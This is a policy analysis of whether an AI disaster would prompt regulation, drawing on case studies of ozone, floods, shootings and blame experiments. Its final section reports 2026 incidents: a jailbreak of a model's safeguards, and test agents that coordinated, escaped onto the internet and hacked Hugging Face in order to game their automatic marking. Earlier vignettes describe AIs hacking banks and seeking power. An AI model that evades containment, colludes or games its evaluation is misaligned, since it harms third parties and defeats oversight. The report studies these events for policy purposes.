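Most of this research starts from a model by John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon thought three things develop more or less independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem. Specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. Politics shifts as elections, interest groups and the public mood make action easier or harder. A policy window opens when all three come together, but somebody, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, still has to connect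 the proposal to the problem while the window is open.

A disaster can make a problem obvious and change the public mood, but it can't produce a workable proposal. This is one reason similar disasters have such different policy results.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for anything that suddenly pushes a problem onto the agenda, including a politician's personal experience. Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents for his book *After Disaster*. He narrowed the term to events that are rare and harmful, that strike a particular place or community, and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. He calls them *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract. A slow disaster such as COVID-19 fits Birkland's definition badly, and so would gradual damage by an AI system in many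 places.

Birkland has since become more doubtful about what such events achieve. His early work implied that they help people learn about the real problem. In a conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he calls that view incomplete at best. An event may break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but it may also change nothing. Large events also become symbols, which each side interprets to suit its goals. Opponents of reform can delay it until people are no longer alarmed and start asking what it would cost.

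The setting of a disaster also matters. Birkland thinks the *Exxon Valdez* spill had such a large effect partly because it fouled a coast that Americans thought of as wilderness, and because television could broadcast the pictures live. The same spill might have drawn less attention in an industrial harbour that was already polluted. Television would have very little to show if an AI agent stole passwords from a bank.

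*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* argues that misinformation and political polarisation, both widespread during COVID-19, have made disasters less able to hold public attention. If so, even the studies below could overstate the effect of a disaster in 2027.

### The ozone hole

The treaty that protects the ozone layer shows all three parts of Kingdon's model working together. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the chemical industry fought wider controls for years.

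Diplomats were working on an ozone treaty before anyone knew about the hole over Antarctica. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, governments decided in 1981 to draft a convention and adopted it in Vienna in March 1985. It provided for research, monitoring and cooperation, but disappointed many people because it contained no controls on CFCs. Two months later, three British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to limit CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals.

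The ozone hole made the problem vivid, particularly once satellite images of it appeared in the news. Proposals were ready because the Vienna Convention had given negotiators a framework and the United Nations Environment Programme organised the talks. They agreed on modest cuts that governments could tighten later, and on trade restrictions against countries that didn't join. Political support had grown too. DuPont, a leading maker of CFCs, had been working on substitutes it expected to sell at a profit, and it switched from opposing international controls to supporting them. The Reagan administration pushed for a strong treaty, although it generally disliked regulation.

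UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* cites a 2015 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the Montreal Protocol would have come five to ten years later without the discovery. Any such estimate is rough, because the talks were under way before the discovery and firm evidence that CFCs were causing the hole arrived only after governments had signed. But a delay of that length is plausible, and it fits Birkland's view that events speed up what people are already doing. A difference of five or ten years would be enormous in AI.

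The ozone hole is an encouraging precedent because it led to strict controls before it had caused a disaster. But DuPont had a replacement product to sell, and a frontier developer forbidden to train larger models has none. The closest equivalent to DuPont's incentive may be that a cap on training would protect whichever company was ahead when it began, and that company might then support it.

### Counting natural disasters

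*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether disasters lead to reform in 85 countries. The study used countries' scores under the Hyogo Framework, a United Nations plan for reducing the harm from natural disasters that governments adopted in 2005. Countries scored their own progress from 1 to 5 on each of the plan's 22 activities.

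The researchers subtracted each country's average score for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015. They then compared this change with the number of disasters in 2007–2011 and the resulting deaths, people affected and economic losses. They measured these disaster figures relative to each country's own history, because a flood that would be routine in Bangladesh might be a national shock in Canada.

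About three-quarters of the countries reported progress. But countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters reported no more progress than the rest, and if anything slightly less. The result held for rich and poor countries, for different kinds of disaster and for four ways of defining a normal year. Chile and Japan both had economic losses several times their usual level. Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase, while Japan's did not change, even though its losses included those from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant.

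Japan's score also leaves out major changes. After Fukushima, the country replaced its nuclear regulator and shut down its reactors, most of them for years, but none of that counted as progress because the framework covers general preparedness. The scores are self-reported, and every country in the sample had at least one disaster, so the study can't compare countries with and without disasters. It does undermine the idea that a worse disaster reliably brings more reform. In Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), Nohrstedt attributed some of the difference between countries to politics after the emergency, when people begin to question their leaders.

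A later study, *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022), matched 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019, such as flood defences and evacuation plans. Disasters had a limited effect overall, and the number of deaths made almost no difference. Economic damage led to more action against the same kind of disaster, but only in countries with stable politics and capable officials. Recent disasters had more effect than older ones.

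One result was that cities which had suffered more disasters took fewer measures against kinds of disaster they had not recently experienced. For example, a city that often floods might build flood walls but neglect heatwaves. The claim about warning shots usually requires the opposite, that an attack by criminals using AI would lead governments to guard against AI systems with aims of their own. The result may not apply to AI, since cities are not national governments and a misuse disaster might resemble a misalignment catastrophe more than a flood resembles a heatwave, but it is a reason to doubt the claim.

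### Thirteen Swiss floods

Glaus and colleagues studied only Switzerland, but over a much longer period, so they could examine what happened before each disaster as well as after it. They found 13 major floods between 1848 and 2020, three of which led to what they call a paradigm shift, a change in the basic aims of flood policy. The table shows those three and three others, with damage in modern values.

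| Flood | Deaths | Damage (million Swiss francs) | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1868 | 50 | 1,400 | **Shift** to a national system of river engineering and forest protection |
| 1910 | 27 | 580 | Minor adjustments |
| 1978 | 9 | 930 | Support for flood-risk zones, which the planning law of 1979 left out |
| 1987 | 8 | 1,300 | **Shift** in a 1991 law that put land-use planning ahead of engineering |
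| 2000 | 16 | 560 | New guidelines, whose main priority officials had already chosen |
| 2005 | 6 | 2,800 | **Shift** to managing floods jointly with other risks and land uses |

The three floods that led to a policy shift were the three most expensive, but not the three deadliest. Only the 2005 flood attracted much press coverage or debate in parliament, so these mattered less than one would expect. Apart from their cost, the three floods had in common an organised group that already wanted the change. The Swiss Forestry Association had blamed floods on deforestation before 1868, but few people had listened. Environmental groups had pressed for a different approach for decades before 1987.

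Three in 13 is 23 per cent, far below the 70 per cent assumed for each link in the chain in the opening example. With so few floods, though, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 5 and 54 per cent. A change in the basic aims of policy is also a high standard that many useful laws would not meet. But 23 per cent may be too high. The shift that Glaus and colleagues connect with the 2005 flood had begun with a national platform in 1997 and guidelines in 2001, so the flood strengthened an existing policy.

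The policy shifts were also slow. The law that followed the 1987 flood took four years, and the main law after the 1868 flood took nine, though a flood plain changes little in that time.

### Shootings and the party in power

Mass shootings, unlike floods, have culprits and an industry that defends itself, and American states have had enough of them to allow a proper comparison. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) uses data on 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all 50 states between 1990 and 2014. It compares the change in a state's legislation after a shooting with the change in other states over the same period, counting only shootings in which at least four people died and leaving out gang violence and most family killings. Because the timing of shootings is close to random, this is closer to an experiment than anything in the history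 of nuclear power.

Luca and colleagues found that a mass shooting led to 15 per cent more gun bills being introduced in that state the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. A shooting roughly doubled the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions where Republicans controlled the legislature, but had no significant effect on the laws passed where Democrats did. They found no significant overall effect on laws that tightened restrictions.

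These estimates are imprecise. Two people read a summary of every law but agreed on whether it tightened or loosened restrictions in only 37 per cent of cases, so that part of the analysis covers only those laws. The method also misses national responses. Shootings that killed ten or more people were an exception, leading both parties to pass more laws tightening restrictions. That result comes from only 11 cases, but Florida provides a later example. In 2018, three weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21. The next year it allowed teachers to carry guns in class.

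The American evidence suggests that the same event can push the law in opposite directions, depending on what the people in power already believed. A Texas legislator argued for arming teachers by saying that "what stops people with guns is other people with guns." AI companies make much the same argument when they say that the answer to attackers with AI is defenders with better AI. Neither argument is absurd. Organisation also matters, and groups in favour of gun control had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. Poliquin later told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected better-informed campaigners for control to have specific policies ready after future shootings, which matches Kingdon's point about proposals.

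Shootings also show that attention depends on how dramatic deaths are rather than how many there are. Mass shootings caused about 0.13 per cent of American gun deaths, but by a rough estimate each of those deaths prompted as many bills as 125 ordinary gun murders. An AI accident that killed 50 people in an afternoon might therefore prompt more legislation than a faulty medical AI system that killed thousands over a decade.

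The timing of events matters as well as their size. *Catalyzing social change* (Berger, Jackson and Kolsarici, 2022) compared 230 mass shootings with 713 gun-control bills in Congress over four decades. Congress considered more bills when shootings came close together, even after allowing for the number of shootings. A one-standard-deviation increase in clustering went with 25 per cent more bills proposed and 34 per cent more passed, although Congress passes so few gun laws that the 34 per cent represents a small number of bills.

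Berger and colleagues model public attention as rising with each shooting and fading in between. In their fuller models, about two-thirds of it survives from one month to the next, so less than 30 per cent would remain after three months and about 8 per cent after six. They inferred attention from the bills instead of measuring it, so the rate is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a commission reporting after seven months would do so when almost all public attention had faded. Several AI incidents within a few months might do more to change policy than a single larger one, provided that people saw them as the same problem.

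### What an international agreement needs

One country can pass a gun law alone, but the strongest response to a disaster, an international agreement, needs several governments. Five conditions seem to separate the disasters that led to such agreements from those that didn't. AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

| Condition | In earlier cases | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
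| An institution that can bring governments together | The International Atomic Energy Agency drafted the conventions after Chernobyl. | **Mostly unmet.** A United Nations panel assesses the science and some countries have AI safety institutes, but no agency has comparable standing. |
| Clear attribution | Fallout led back to one Soviet reactor. Governments still dispute the origin of COVID-19. | **Uncertain.** It would depend on the event. |
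| Harm that crosses borders | Three Mile Island harmed no other country and led to no treaty. | **Easily met.** People use the same models all over the world. |
| Political alignment | Washington and the chemical industry both came to support controls on CFCs. | **Mostly unmet.** The United States and China treat AI as a contest. |
| Ready solutions | Substitutes for CFCs were on the way. | **Partly met.** Proposals for reporting incidents and capping computing power exist, but no proven cure for misalignment does. |

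Even the more promising entries need work. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a field in which organisations define, classify, report and analyse incidents differently, which makes incidents hard to compare. Governments would also need to know when an incident is serious enough to involve other countries. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), by researchers at Arcadia Impact and The Future Society, tests possible criteria against real incidents, and its literature review found no earlier attempt to do so. Diplomats had a draft treaty on the ozone layer before scientists reported the ozone hole, whereas researchers are still working out when governments should contact each other about an AI incident.

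The list of conditions comes from a handful of well-known disasters, so it suffers from the selection bias it ought to correct, and with five conditions and so few cases it is easy to find a pattern that fits. Fukushima does not fit the list easily. It had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, a known cause and the same agency to organise a response, but it produced only a non-binding action plan. This may be because most of the fallout landed in Japan or the Pacific, or because the conventions of 1986 had already filled the most obvious gap. Governments have also agreed treaties without a disaster, as they did on Antarctica in 1959 and outer space in 1967, when few people yet had much to lose from the restrictions.

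### Whether AI is a special case

Some people who want to stop AI development think all these comparisons are mistaken. They argue that politicians could wait for a flood or a school shooting before acting because the victims would almost certainly be other people, whereas a misaligned AI system could kill everyone, including presidents and their families. They expect politicians to treat AI like the threat of war with a rival power once they understand this. They add that governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one, and could do the same with AI without a disaster.

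The history of nuclear weapons suggests that leaders who believe a technology is powerful enough to kill them may decide to get it before their enemies do. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make an extremely powerful bomb. The American government eventually believed the warning and responded by building the bomb. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but the Americans wanted international control first and the Soviets wanted the existing bombs destroyed first. The American stockpile grew from a handful in 1946 to more than 30,000 in the mid-1960s.

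Personal danger doesn't guarantee that politicians will act to prevent the next disaster either. COVID-19 put the British prime minister in intensive care and an American president in hospital, and killed a sitting member of Congress. Congress still refused to pay for most of the plan to prevent the next pandemic. By then vaccines had made its members much safer, and the next pandemic seemed abstract again. A campaigner could fairly reply that AI might frighten politicians more, because no pandemic threatens to kill everybody.

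But politicians would first have to believe that the danger is real. In 1939 physicists could measure the energy released by splitting a uranium atom, and others could repeat the measurement. Nobody can yet measure the chance that a future AI system will escape control, and experts disagree widely about it. People hope a warning shot would convince politicians. The objection shows that a disaster may not be necessary, since good arguments or a harmless scare could also convince them, but it doesn't show what they would do once convinced.

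The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is probably the best test, because it convinced the leaders of both superpowers that they might soon die. Although it was a near miss rather than a catastrophe, within eight months they agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and within ten they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The first agreement to limit the number of long-range missiles took another nine years.

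## Whether an AI disaster would be blamed on AI

Suppose AI systems disrupt a country's hospitals for a week and 5,000 patients die. The public might blame a hostile government, as after 11 September, or the company that built the systems, as after Three Mile Island, or it might never agree on who was to blame, as after COVID-19. With the same death toll, the three answers differ first in whom the public would blame, and then in what governments would do.

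### Comparing two disasters

The eight criteria from *Warning shots for AI existential risk* can be used to compare disasters in advance. One of them, a workable policy with well-placed advocates, depends on what people have prepared, so it would be much the same for any disaster. The table applies the other seven to a pandemic that someone starts with AI help and to an attack by AI agents on infrastructure.

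| Criterion | Pandemic begun with AI help | AI-run attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely**, given what AI can do | Yes. Models already help more people to work on dangerous pathogens, and safeguards are imperfect. | Yes. Hackers have cut off power and fuel before, and they now have AI agents. |
| **Timely** enough for a response | Doubtful. A severe pandemic could exhaust governments while AI development carried on. | Probably. Current abilities may be enough. |
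| **Visceral** | Yes | Yes, if it interrupts daily life |
| **Sudden** | Mostly, though a pandemic spreads over months | Doubtful. Attacks may get worse so gradually that people grow used to them. |
| **Unexpected** | Yes | Doubtful. Experts and films have predicted such attacks for years. |
| **Attributed** to AI | Very doubtful | Likely |
| **Backlash** against AI development | Doubtful. Scientists would use AI to look for treatments. | Doubtful. Anger may turn on the attacker, or into demand for defensive AI. |

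Neither event meets all seven criteria. The pandemic's greatest weakness is attribution, and the attack's is backlash.

The criteria may be too strict, because a disaster can evidently affect politics without being a surprise, although surprise may help. Mass shootings no longer surprise anyone in American politics, yet Congress considered more gun bills when shootings came close together. *The China Syndrome* had prepared cinema audiences for a nuclear accident, which probably made Three Mile Island more frightening. Blame seems more important than surprise, because it is hard to see how a disaster would lead to restrictions on an industry that nobody blamed for it.

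### A pandemic of uncertain origin

Suppose a man with some training in biology makes a virus in a rented laboratory, with an AI model helping him through steps he had failed at before. He dies in the first wave of the pandemic. To blame AI on good evidence, investigators would have to establish that someone made the virus and that it didn't come from an animal, identify the man, and show that he could not have succeeded without the model.

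Investigators might not be able to establish where a pandemic came from. Scientists still don't know where the 1918 influenza pandemic began, and governments still dispute the origin of COVID-19. The usual methods, such as tracing the earliest cases and comparing viral genomes, reveal even less about whether someone used AI to make a virus. A virus made with AI help might look no different from a natural one.

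The best evidence would be the man's conversations with the model, if they still existed. AI companies don't keep every conversation indefinitely, and may keep one for longer only if their safeguards have flagged it as dangerous. Safeguards that failed to stop the man might also have failed to flag his conversations. He could have spread his questions over several accounts and several companies' models, so that no single conversation looked alarming. A company that did find the record might prefer to hide it. A careful attacker would instead run an open-weight model on his own computer, which would leave no company with a record.

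The FBI had the envelopes from the anthrax attacks and still took nearly six years to trace the spores to a particular flask. Investigators of an AI-assisted pandemic would have less evidence.

However, people sometimes assign blame without proof, as the Trump White House did when it blamed a laboratory for COVID-19. A government that disliked AI companies could blame them for a pandemic on equally thin evidence, even if the outbreak was natural. Uncertainty about a pandemic's origin therefore makes blame slower and less predictable, but doesn't rule it out.

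### Queues for petrol

In May 2021 criminals used ransomware to lock the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and jet fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company stopped the flow of fuel and paid a $4.4 million ransom, although the attack caused no physical damage and never reached the pipeline's controls. Drivers queued at petrol stations and hoarded fuel, prices jumped, and the White House became involved.

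Hackers had done something technically harder in Ukraine in 2015, when they broke into three electricity distributors and cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours. The next year they briefly disabled a substation outside Kyiv, apparently after trying to cause a much longer power cut. These attacks made little lasting impression outside the security profession, perhaps partly because they happened in Ukraine, far from most of the world's large news organisations. Still, an AI agent that emptied petrol stations for a week would probably cause more alarm than one that broke into a power grid with no noticeable effect, even if the second attack took more skill.

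AI's part in such an attack would be fairly easy to establish. Between 2025 and 2026 hackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies, and how quickly they changed their code showed that they were using AI agents. In other cases the company that runs the model may announce the misuse itself, as Anthropic did in 2025. But when a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was not immediately clear whether AI had contributed.

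AI may also escape blame when its role is obvious but routine. If hackers use AI in every attack, people may pay little attention to it, just as few people respond to email fraud by demanding limits on email.

Within a month of the cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline, the US government ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks. The new duty fell on the likely victims, not on the makers of any tool the criminals used. After an AI attack, a government could similarly tell water companies to improve their security and leave AI developers alone.

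### A criminal or a company

An accident seems likely to do more harm to the AI industry than misuse, since there would be no criminal to blame instead. Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people assign blame in such cases in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, and their results mostly support this, with one large exception.

In one study, British and American volunteers read short stories in which an AI system and a person were both involved in stealing money from bank accounts. Different groups read different versions and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

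| What happened in the story | Blame on the person | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person tells the AI to hack bank accounts, and it does. | 87 | 47 |
| The person asks the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack. | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides by itself to seek power, and hacks to pay for it. | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the person to hack bank accounts, and the person does. | 87 | 57 |

People mainly blamed the criminal when a criminal gave the order, and the AI when the AI chose the crime. The last row is the closest to a biological attack, because in such an attack a model would give advice and a person would do the laboratory work. In that row, people blamed the person much more than the AI, even though the crime had been the AI's idea.

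The exception came when Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Volunteers rated the developer's blame at about 80 points in both versions, even though a criminal had ordered the theft in the first. They also blamed the user less than before, especially when the user had only asked for money. Their view of the AI hardly changed.

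A human culprit therefore doesn't protect a developer who had good reason to expect the crime. In the stories the developer's negligence was a given, but a real company would dispute it, and the outcome might depend on internal emails and test results. Some of that evidence would be easy to find, because frontier developers publish reports on the dangers of their own models. A report that listed exactly this kind of attack as a risk could do the company a lot of damage.

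In another version of the story, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out. When the person had asked only for money, the tool got 79 points and the model 70, and the person's share fell from 50 to 28. Many real accidents would involve a frontier developer's model inside another company's product, used by a hospital or a power company that had bought it. The public might blame the product's maker or the hospital more than the frontier developer. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* raises a similar worry about armed police robots. People who saw one attack a crowd might blame the police and the robot's manufacturer without thinking about the companies that develop advanced AI.

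Some people also find it senseless to blame a machine. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports experiments that included a failed attempt to vary how independent an AI system seemed. Participants' explanations suggested that whether they blamed the system depended mostly on whether they thought a machine could be at fault. It is also hard to infer a political response from a high blame rating for "the AI", because a legislature can't punish a model and would have to punish a company or nobody.

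These experiments were small; each of Carro and Lagnado's studies had between 50 and about 160 people. Nobody died in the bank stories, and the volunteers rated blame but didn't say what laws they wanted. Even so, the results support the view that an accident is more likely than misuse to make people angry at the industry, unless the developer knowingly or carelessly made the misuse possible. If Shah and colleagues are right that severe accidents are less likely than severe misuse, the kind of disaster that would most threaten AI companies is also one of the less likely kinds.

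### The picture people already hold

People can blame AI for a disaster without fearing the next, more capable system. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern Branwen calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His main example is Sydney, the persona of a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in 2023. Sydney threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It could do neither, so people joked about the threats and set them to music. Microsoft treated the behaviour as an easily fixed bug. Similar personas turned up in later models but were no longer news.

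Branwen thinks people can take near misses as evidence of either danger or safety. Some look at the false alarms of the Cold War and conclude that humanity was lucky to avoid a nuclear war, while others note that nobody has bombed a city with nuclear weapons since 1945 and conclude that the danger was exaggerated. Similarly, before many industrial accidents, staff learn to ignore faults because nothing terrible follows, until several faults occur together.

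Branwen's argument is stronger against harmless alarms than against the events the claim is mostly about, because nobody would laugh at a disaster that killed thousands. Elmore applies a similar argument to disasters that do kill people. She thinks an event warns only those who already have a picture of the world in which it matters. Her own warning was ChatGPT, which hurt nobody. She knew the debate about whether computers could master human language, and many linguists would have said that a machine needed built-in rules of grammar. When she saw one hold a conversation without them, she concluded that AI would surpass humans in her lifetime. Within months she had left her job and founded PauseAI US. Millions of others used ChatGPT for tasks such as writing emails without taking it as a warning.

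Elmore therefore wants campaigners to teach people the general idea that AI is becoming more powerful faster than anyone is learning to control it. She is wary of relying on detailed scenarios because an audience may mistake them for predictions and fail to recognise a disaster that happens differently.

Other disasters give Elmore's argument some support. Anti-nuclear campaigners had spent years explaining the dangers of reactors before Three Mile Island, and American legislators drew opposite lessons from the same shootings. A shared understanding may also be harder to create now. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an EA Forum post, argues that political groups live in "different realities" that algorithms select for them. But Elmore's argument is hard to disprove, because if a disaster changes nothing, she can say that campaigners hadn't prepared the public well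 enough.

The public could also blame a developer without seeing a reason to cap training. Carro and Lagnado's volunteers didn't need to be taught about AI to blame a careless developer, and lc's argument depends only on that sort of anger. But anger about a faulty product usually leads to lawsuits, recalls and safety tests. A cap on training makes sense only to people who believe that a more capable model would be *more* dangerous than the one that did the harm. People may not learn this from an early disaster because, as the website If Anyone Builds It argues, it would almost certainly come from a system much less intelligent than the ones its writers fear. They might conclude that the system failed because it wasn't intelligent enough, and ask for a more intelligent one.

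The bank experiments offer a small sign of this problem. Volunteers blamed an AI that sought power for itself no more than one that took an illegal shortcut to please its user. Specialists who worry about misalignment would find the power-seeking AI far more alarming, but the volunteers did not share their view of the danger.

### What would move a sceptic

One study asked sceptics what would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median sceptic initially put the chance of AI causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 at 0.1 per cent, while the median worried participant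 put it at 25 per cent. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 0.12 and 20 per cent, although each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. The crux that would most narrow the gap between the two sides was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The table gives the median sceptic's answers to that question and three others.

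| Event by 2030 | Chance of it happening (per cent) | Estimate of AI catastrophe if it did (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1 | 1 |
| AI causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 3 | 0.25 |
| AI causes two deadly disasters, the second larger than the first | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters as a group come to think the risk is at least 5 per cent | 5 | 1 |

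It seems that a disaster would do little to change sceptics' minds. Even 10,000 deaths would raise the median sceptic's estimate only from 0.1 to 0.25 per cent, and the best shared crux would raise it to 1 per cent.

But the estimates include whatever the sceptics expected people to do about the event. One of them told the organisers that a limited incident "could decrease risk if it raised enough of an alarm". Someone who expected governments to respond to 10,000 deaths by halting AI would have little reason to raise an estimate of the risk in 2100, and might lower it. Similarly, six members of the worried group lowered their estimates during the study. Three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4, although GPT-4 had caused no deaths.

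People who think a disaster is unlikely can still worry about it. The same sceptic thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high. By that reasoning, a rise in the estimated chance from 0.1 to 1 per cent could justify strict regulation.

The figures are also rough. The sceptics' median answer was 0.32 per cent when they spent about ten minutes on the question about two disasters, and 1.3 per cent when they spent about an hour on a similar question. The worried group's answer fell from 37 to 17 per cent. With only 11 people on each side, a few people changing their minds can move the median a long way. All the answers were also given when AI was much less capable than it is now.

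The last row of the table may be the most useful. For each group, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would take it seriously if superforecasters changed their minds, but most sceptics would not adjust their estimates at all if leading AI safety researchers became much less worried. So after a disaster, sceptics might look to experts they already trust to interpret it.

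The sceptics could be right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the study, wrote that a long argument that fails to persuade good forecasters is probably a bad one, especially since these forecasters had little to lose by changing their minds. If so, they would be right to avoid concluding too much from one disaster.

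### Voters and officials

Superforecasters are probably among the hardest people to persuade. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and barely changed their estimate. Most voters have thought about AI risk far less, and believing that voters are angry may be enough to make a politician act.

Some evidence suggests that newcomers change their minds easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk afterwards, and none lowered it. This single event changed their views more than eight weeks of argument changed those of the superforecasters. However, these people had chosen to attend, so they were probably more open to the idea than most, and the study doesn't show how long the change lasted.

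Voters may not need much persuading that governments should act. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found broad support for regulating AI. Support was higher among people who thought AI very risky, but it did not vary with political ideology or trust in government. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews earlier research in which support tended to rise when people learned about specific risks, such as the misuse of AI for surveillance. However, it lists ideology among the influences on people's views, and the history of American gun laws suggests that party differences could grow once legislators had a specific bill to debate.

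People can agree in a survey that AI "requires regulation" without giving anything up. Elmore believes that most people already distrust AI companies and would welcome a pause, but that they care more about other things. If she is right, a disaster would only have to make AI matter more to voters, for a few months, than the cost of living, which is much easier than changing what they believe.

That might be enough to get a law passed, but not to decide what the law says. Voters who want something done about AI could be satisfied by longer prison sentences for hackers, a new testing agency or a ban on selling one model. Somebody who wanted a limit on development would have to persuade them, while they were still paying attention, that models nobody had built yet were the greater danger.

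## How governments and companies responded to AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. That year's events are the most direct evidence so far of what an AI disaster would do, because they involve today's AI companies and politicians rather than the reactor builders of 1979. But they are much smaller than the disasters this report considers. The break-in killed nobody, and few people outside the industry would have noticed it without the news reports. A weak response to such an event doesn't show that the response to 5,000 deaths would be weak. A strong response would be better evidence, since people would presumably react at least as strongly to something worse.

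### Mythos and the June restrictions

The hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 led mainly to fixes by the company itself. Officials in Washington became alarmed in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that Mythos worried much of the national security establishment and financial regulators, who feared more attacks on banks. Until then, the Trump administration had been removing what little AI regulation President Biden had left behind.

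In early June, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to protect their networks against AI-powered attacks and to develop a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of frontier models. The order invited companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, but ruled out mandatory licensing.

The government became firmer within days. Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone, including its own employees. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after strengthening Fable's safeguards and agreeing to help develop a common scale for rating jailbreaks. OpenAI also held back its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request, and made it widely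 available on 9 July.

These measures were limits on release on the response ladder, though for 19 days the export controls also kept Anthropic's staff from using the models. The federal government had taken no stronger action by early December. No disaster had occurred; the government acted because a business partner had found a flaw. It could act quickly because it already had the legal power, and it could lift the controls just as easily once Anthropic had repaired the safeguards. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, which the administration denies.

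### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using problems so hard that some may have had no solution. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing that about 10,000 agents took part, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to help break into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

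OpenAI first thought the agents wanted the test answers. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers by cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In May, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty let the test continue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates of the events that followed. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it without knowing whose agents were responsible, and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether OpenAI's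 data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

The harm was limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

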